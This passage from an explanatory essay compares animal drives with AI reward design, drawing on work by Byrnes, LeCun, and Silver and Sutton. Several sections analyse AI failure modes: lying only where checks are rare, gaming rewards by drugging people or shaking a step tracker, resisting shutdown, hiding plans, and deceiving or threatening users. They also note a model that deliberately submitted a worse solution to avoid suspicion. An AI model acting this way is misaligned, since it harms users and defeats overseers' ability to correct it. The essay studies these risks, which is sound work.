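In this sketch, the general habit comes to dominate when there are more than 100 tasks. If it starts out ten times rarer, the threshold rises to 1,000. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of trade-off in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward seeking dominate even when it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal account of why some traits become more common during training. It quantifies the training pressures involved, so researchers can test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

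Like reward seeking, trying to do what the user intends is a general strategy that the model can practise on every task, so variety by itself doesn't favour reward seeking. Reward seeking gains an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, such as a hardcoded answer or a broken promise. A designer who wants both variety and a helpful model therefore has to keep those tasks rare, or tell the model to do what the grader rewards, as in inoculation prompting.

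### Rewards a model gives itself

All of these rewards come from outside the model. The nearest counterpart to an animal's internal reward is a number that the model computes from its own answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for its confidence in its answers to mathematics problems, without checking whether they were right. The model improved at mathematics about as much as one trained with the correct answers.

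Another method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question many times. It treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that agrees. According to the summary in *What is Reinforcement Learning?*, this more than tripled a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without anyone supplying the answers.

A model can teach itself something it doesn't know. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one tempting wrong answer. It answers each of 80 questions correctly 60% of the time, and each of the other 20 correctly 40% of the time.

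| | 80 questions | 20 questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Agreement with the majority before training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct after training | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement with the majority after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training raises the model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Asking the untrained model each question many times and taking its most common answer would also give 80%. Training makes the model give that answer at the first attempt, and it can raise accuracy above 80% only if practice on some questions helps with others. The model also stops giving the right answer to 20 questions that it used to get right 40% of the time. Because all its attempts now agree, further training on the same reward cannot restore those answers.

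A model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that training on majority votes at first rivalled training on correct answers. With longer training, performance collapsed as the model learned to give consistent answers that were unrelated to the question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines whether having the model try more varied answers can prevent this collapse.

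The reward in these experiments is about as internal as a reward could be, which is what Ott wanted for artificial agents. But the same weights produce both the answers and the vote used to judge them, so every update that changes the answers also changes the vote. The model can raise its reward by being right more often or by giving more uniform answers, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

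A thirsty mouse has no such second route. Learning can change what it drinks and what it expects from a drink, but not whether the water dilutes its blood. When sham drinking made an animal's prediction wrong, a bodily signal that learning couldn't alter corrected the prediction. The finch does learn the standard for its song, but it can't revise that standard to suit its own singing.

Innate circuits can be fooled, as artificial sweeteners show, but fooling them doesn't rewrite them. A designer can get part of this advantage by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The learner may still find answers that the copy wrongly approves, as it can with any reward model, but changes in the learner no longer change the standard. The copy's mistakes would also remain, and only something outside the model, such as a known solution or a test that runs the code, could reveal them.

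## Proposals to give AI innate drives

A language model that grades its own answers can change its grading standard as it learns. Several researchers want to build AI more like an animal's brain, where innate circuits mostly keep the same standard while the rest of the brain learns. The difficulty is that these circuits can respond to salt on the tongue but can't recognize honesty or an admired colleague, because the brain has to learn those concepts first.

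### Two subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, whose rules come from the genome. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its rules might include producing goosebumps in the cold and rewarding the cortex for finding food when the body is short of it.

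Byrnes thinks this explains why animals with similar learning machinery can be so different. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, while the one in a person rewards gaining status. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on the reward.

Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates already had both subsystems, and that compassion and curiosity depend on the steering subsystem as much as hunger does. These claims distinguish the scheme from a similar but discredited theory, that a primitive "reptilian brain" lies beneath a newer, rational one.

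Each subsystem also has its own sensory processing. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird, and Byrnes attributes this to a circuit in the brainstem. The visual cortex may also learn to recognize the shape. But the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent this or any other learned concept, so it can't wire those neurons to innate responses such as running away.

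### How a new idea can trigger an old reaction

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, explains Byrnes's solution in the magazine Asterisk. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The shame seems to involve an innate negative reward, yet no innate circuit could encode what a scientist is.

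Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors called thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for crying or goosebumps. Marblestone's example of laughter shows how this could work:

1. A parent tickles a baby. Circuits in the hypothalamus detect mild signs of danger but no serious threat, and they trigger laughter.
2. A thought assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem. It strengthens the inputs that help it predict laughter and weakens the others.
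3. As the child grows up, the cortex learns more abstract kinds of harmless danger, such as a friend's mock insult. Thinking of one activates some of the neurons that the assessor already relies on.
4. The assessor predicts laughter, and the steering subsystem produces it, although nobody has touched the child.

The genome doesn't need to specify what a joke is. It only needs to connect each assessor to the right innate reaction.

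The error rule that explains blocking can alone separate useful inputs from useless ones. Suppose an assessor has one input that is active during mock attacks and another that is active whenever the lights are on. Both inputs have a starting weight of 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the prediction is the sum of the weights on the active inputs.

| Event | Predicted laughter | Actual laughter | New weight, mock attack | New weight, lights |
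|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock attack, lights on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lights on only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mock attack, lights on | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Lights on only | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

With more practice, the weights approach 1 and 0. If a joke now activates the mock-attack input in the dark, the assessor predicts laughter with a strength of 0.625.

Under this rule alone, jokes would soon stop being funny. A joke involves no tickling, so the innate circuits would correct the assessor each time, lowering its weights. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem can accept an assessor's prediction as its own output, which leaves no error to learn from, and that it overrides the prediction only when it has other evidence. The fading relief from repeated sham drinking may be such an override, since the subsystem could still detect from the blood that no water had arrived.

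Marblestone also applies the theory to zebra finches, suggesting that they build something like a thought assessor for how well their song matches their tutor's. This is less convincing than the laughter example. An assessor learns by predicting an innate signal, and it isn't clear what innate signal could indicate how closely a finch's song matches that of one particular adult.

### What cell types can show

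Some evidence for the division comes from maps of cell types across the whole mouse brain, which several teams published in 2023. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the variety of cell types is greatest in deeper regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. Different areas of the cortex mostly share the same cell types, while small areas of the hypothalamus often have types of their own.

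Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which T is the number of cell types in a region, N is its number of neurons, and c and k are constants:

T = c·Nᵏ

The exponent k is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With a hypothetical k of 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has only about 1.6 times as many cell types, while with a k of 1.1 it has about 12.6 times as many. This pattern is consistent with evolution having expanded the learning subsystem by copying a general-purpose design and the steering subsystem by adding specialized circuits.

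The paper isn't independent support for the theory, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the concept and thank him for help with the writing. The cell maps are independent of the theory, but they don't show that the extra cell types compute reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. That could take many specialized cells without any of them computing reward.

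Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence about drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells in these regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made people feel shame or despair. Marblestone adds that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This is consistent with a brain that has many separate teaching signals, but it does not necessarily mean that the brain has thought assessors.

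None of this tests Byrnes's explanation of how innate circuits respond to learned concepts. Marblestone says the theory's biology and algorithms are not fully worked out, and testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes likewise says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that the hypotheses about social instincts need experimental data to ground the "armchair hypothesizing".

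A smaller experiment could test whether the brain has separate predictors for separate reactions. According to Marblestone, researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats. They could teach rats that one sound comes before tickling and another before a shock, then silence a candidate predictor of laughter. If Byrnes is right, the rats should stop laughing at the first sound but still laugh when tickled and still fear the second sound. If the brain has only a general predictor of good and bad, silencing it should disrupt the learned reactions to both sounds.

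### Which drives would a designer include?

Byrnes sorts possible drives for an AI into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for it to become intelligent. Others, such as compassion and guilt, are part of human nature, but an AI could probably be intelligent without them. The rest would be inventions, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

Byrnes expects developers to start with curiosity and drives they invent themselves, such as a reward for a rising bank balance. That reward is easy to program and would work well until the AI became capable enough to raise the balance by fraud. Nobody yet knows how to program compassion, and developers wouldn't need it to make an impressive product.

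### Punishing lies or punishing getting caught

Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with the example of a designer who wants an honest AI and penalizes it for lying. If the reward function depends only on the AI's outward behaviour, it can penalize only the lies that somebody detects, so in practice it penalizes the AI for getting caught.

Suppose every lie earns 1 extra point, and a lie that somebody detects also brings a penalty of 10. The AI does half its work where people detect 50% of lies and half where they detect 5%. The expected reward for lying, compared with 0 for honesty, is:

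- Where checks are common: 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4
- Where checks are rare: 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.5

A weak learner that can't tell the two situations apart gets −1.75 on average for lying, so it learns to be honest. Under the same reward function, a more capable learner that can tell them apart learns to lie where checks are rare. Raising the penalty to 100 would discourage lying in both situations, but no penalty has any effect where lies are never detected.

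Byrnes calls reward functions that depend only on outward events "behaviorist". The human brain also seems to have rewards that depend on thoughts. Someone can feel terrible about a distant friend's suffering even if nobody will ever know how they reacted, or feel a rush of pleasure on realizing that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. Byrnes thinks that thought assessors make such rewards possible by connecting patterns in the learning subsystem to innate social circuits.

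Some artificial rewards already depend on the agent's internal state. A curiosity reward based on prediction error, for instance, depends on what the agent expected. An honesty reward of this kind would penalize the AI when a detector inside it responds to the AI representing its own statement as false, even if no person checked the statement.

But training still favours any lie that the internal detector misses, and a learner might come to represent its lies in a way the detector doesn't recognize. The approach therefore needs a detector that stays reliable as the learner's thoughts change. Byrnes has suggested that brains might partly manage this for compassion by updating the relevant predictor only when another person is present, but he doesn't claim to have a working design for AI.

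### LeCun's fixed cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with hard-wired drives. Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta, describes a planner that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions. It chooses actions that it expects to keep its "discomfort" low. A module called the intrinsic cost calculates present discomfort by a fixed rule, and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. The intrinsic cost is therefore a reward with the sign reversed, while LeCun's critic estimates value. (Singh and colleagues use "critic" for the part that computes reward.)

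The fixed rule might make the agent uncomfortable when its battery is low or it is near extreme heat, and comfortable when it is standing up, exploring something new, interacting with people or perceiving that someone nearby is happy. The module can evaluate imagined futures as well as the present. LeCun's agent could therefore work out how good a drink would be when its needs changed, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to taste the drink first.

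LeCun wants the module to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Fixing the module would prevent the kind of collapse that occurs when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, but it wouldn't ensure that the original rule was good.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes argues that innate drives can give an AI reasons to resist human control. An agent that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. An agent that dislikes pain has a reason to prevent people from causing it, and a curious one has a reason to escape a boring job. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning and almost any other goal is easier to achieve with more power.

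The social drives are meant to counteract this, but LeCun describes them only briefly, so Byrnes imagines one way to build them. People rate video clips for signs of joy, praise and pain, a neural network learns to predict their ratings, and the designer freezes the network and puts it in the cost module. An AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the AI would necessarily choose this plan, but he guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely.

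LeCun's cost module receives the agent's own learned description of the world rather than raw video, and that description might include whether people are free or healthy. But the pattern that represents "healthy" may change as the agent keeps learning, while the cost module has to stay the same, so its fixed rule could end up responding to the wrong things. Thought assessors are supposed to solve this problem, and LeCun's design needs some equivalent.

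### Rewards that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue for a reward function that can change. They object to training AI on experts' opinions of its answers, because the experts judge an action before seeing what it leads to, and the AI can't discover strategies that they fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. For example, an AI that suggests a cake recipe could be rewarded based on a person's report of how the cake tasted, rather than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

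If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Learning would happen at two levels, with the agent learning to increase the reward and the network using the user's satisfaction to adjust that reward. User satisfaction would be the standard for selecting a reward function, as evolutionary fitness was in Singh and colleagues' simulations.

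Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that adjustment won't help if every available reward function is bad. One example is an AI that straps the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. With some made-up numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Plan | Steps recorded (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward for steps | Reward for steps + 2 × sleep |
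|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausting exercise | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate exercise | 7 | 8 | 7 | 23 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 50 | 8 | 50 | 66 |

If the reward counts only steps, the agent prefers exhausting exercise to moderate exercise. After the tired user complains, the system adds sleep to the reward, and moderate exercise then scores higher. This is the improvement Silver and Sutton have in mind. But attaching the step counter to a paint shaker scores highest under both rewards, and it would with any positive weight on steps. Byrnes calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit".

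The table may be unfair to Silver and Sutton, because their network can do more than add up measurements. It also receives the agent's interactions with the user, so it could learn to disregard the tracker after the user complained. Byrnes acknowledges that their description is vague and that this reading of it may be wrong. But if the user's feedback counts toward the reward, an AI could also increase its reward by deceiving or threatening the user.

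Silver and Sutton's main answer is that people can correct a bad reward function before it does too much damage. In their example, an AI that makes paperclips would notice people's concern and change course long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI progress. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents acting independently for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene.

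Byrnes agrees that correction works well today, since developers routinely turn off an agent, change its reward and try again. The disagreement is about what happens when an AI can foresee the correction. If it wants to keep making paperclips, it has a reason to hide its plans until nobody can stop it. The Anthropic model that submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion showed this kind of concealment, but it was hiding a stolen answer, which is much easier than hiding a plan to take over a factory.

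LeCun fixes the reward rule to prevent drift, but this also keeps people from correcting mistakes in it. Silver and Sutton let people correct the rule, which leaves it open to drift. Byrnes thinks that a good reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one.

### How much of human learning comes from reward?

Byrnes argues that brains are worth studying by comparing human drivers with self-driving cars. A person can learn to drive in about a week with little instruction, while teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

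Commenters on the post objected that the person has had a lot of help. Evolution shaped human vision and movement, and a learner driver has spent years moving around and watching other people drive. Engineers have also redesigned cars, roads and signs for over a century to suit human abilities. One commenter pointed out that a new immigrant who speaks no English can't pass the British theory test, and that this has nothing to do with the immigrant's reward function. LeCun also asks how teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, and suggests that their models of the world explain it.

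These objections are good reasons not to attribute fast learning to better rewards. They are weaker against Byrnes's main argument, that reward influences what a learner comes to care about. A person and an AI could learn to drive equally quickly and still differ in whether they minded hitting a pedestrian.

### Would human drives make AI kind?

Byrnes's best evidence that a suitable reward function exists is that people are often kind when they have nothing to gain. But people with ordinary human drives are also often cruel. Byrnes describes Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans and took their land, even though they could have gained from trade, to show what a more powerful group might do to a weaker one. The example is awkward for proposals to copy human drives, because most of those Europeans presumably had innate social drives. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people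 do.

A designer could try to include compassion and leave out spite and the desire for status. That would require understanding the circuits behind each drive separately, and they may not be separable. The drive to win other people's approval, for example, can lead someone to help a stranger or to join in mocking one.

Innate drives can also stop serving their purpose when the world changes. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate according to day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. Human appetites for sugar and approval are similarly mismatched to a world of processed food and social media. An AI that transformed its surroundings could make its own drives unsuited to them.

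### Do language models need a steering subsystem?

Today's language models don't develop in the way these proposals describe, because they can pick up kind behaviour from human text before they receive any reward. Byrnes accepts that this makes current models less likely to be secretly indifferent to human welfare. His warning is about agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. Marblestone says that if larger language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain would be of little use to AI safety.

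The two kinds of AI may become more alike, because developers are using more reinforcement learning to train language models. Later versions of o3 were more sensitive than earlier ones to what they believed the grader wanted, as one would expect from Byrnes's argument about detected lies.

Language models may also make part of the problem easier. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects trouble partly because reward functions are written in code, not natural language, but Constitutional AI uses principles written in natural language. The model that applies them has already learned what honesty means, so nobody has to build the concept from innate reactions. A frozen judge of this kind is more like a thought assessor than a line of code, although the learner may still fool it.

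Researchers could compare these approaches in small models. They could train one group with penalties for lies that a judge detects in the model's answers, and another with penalties based on the model's internal activity. They could then give both groups chances to lie where the judge couldn't catch them, and check whether either group had learned to hide its lies, using a detector that played no part in training.
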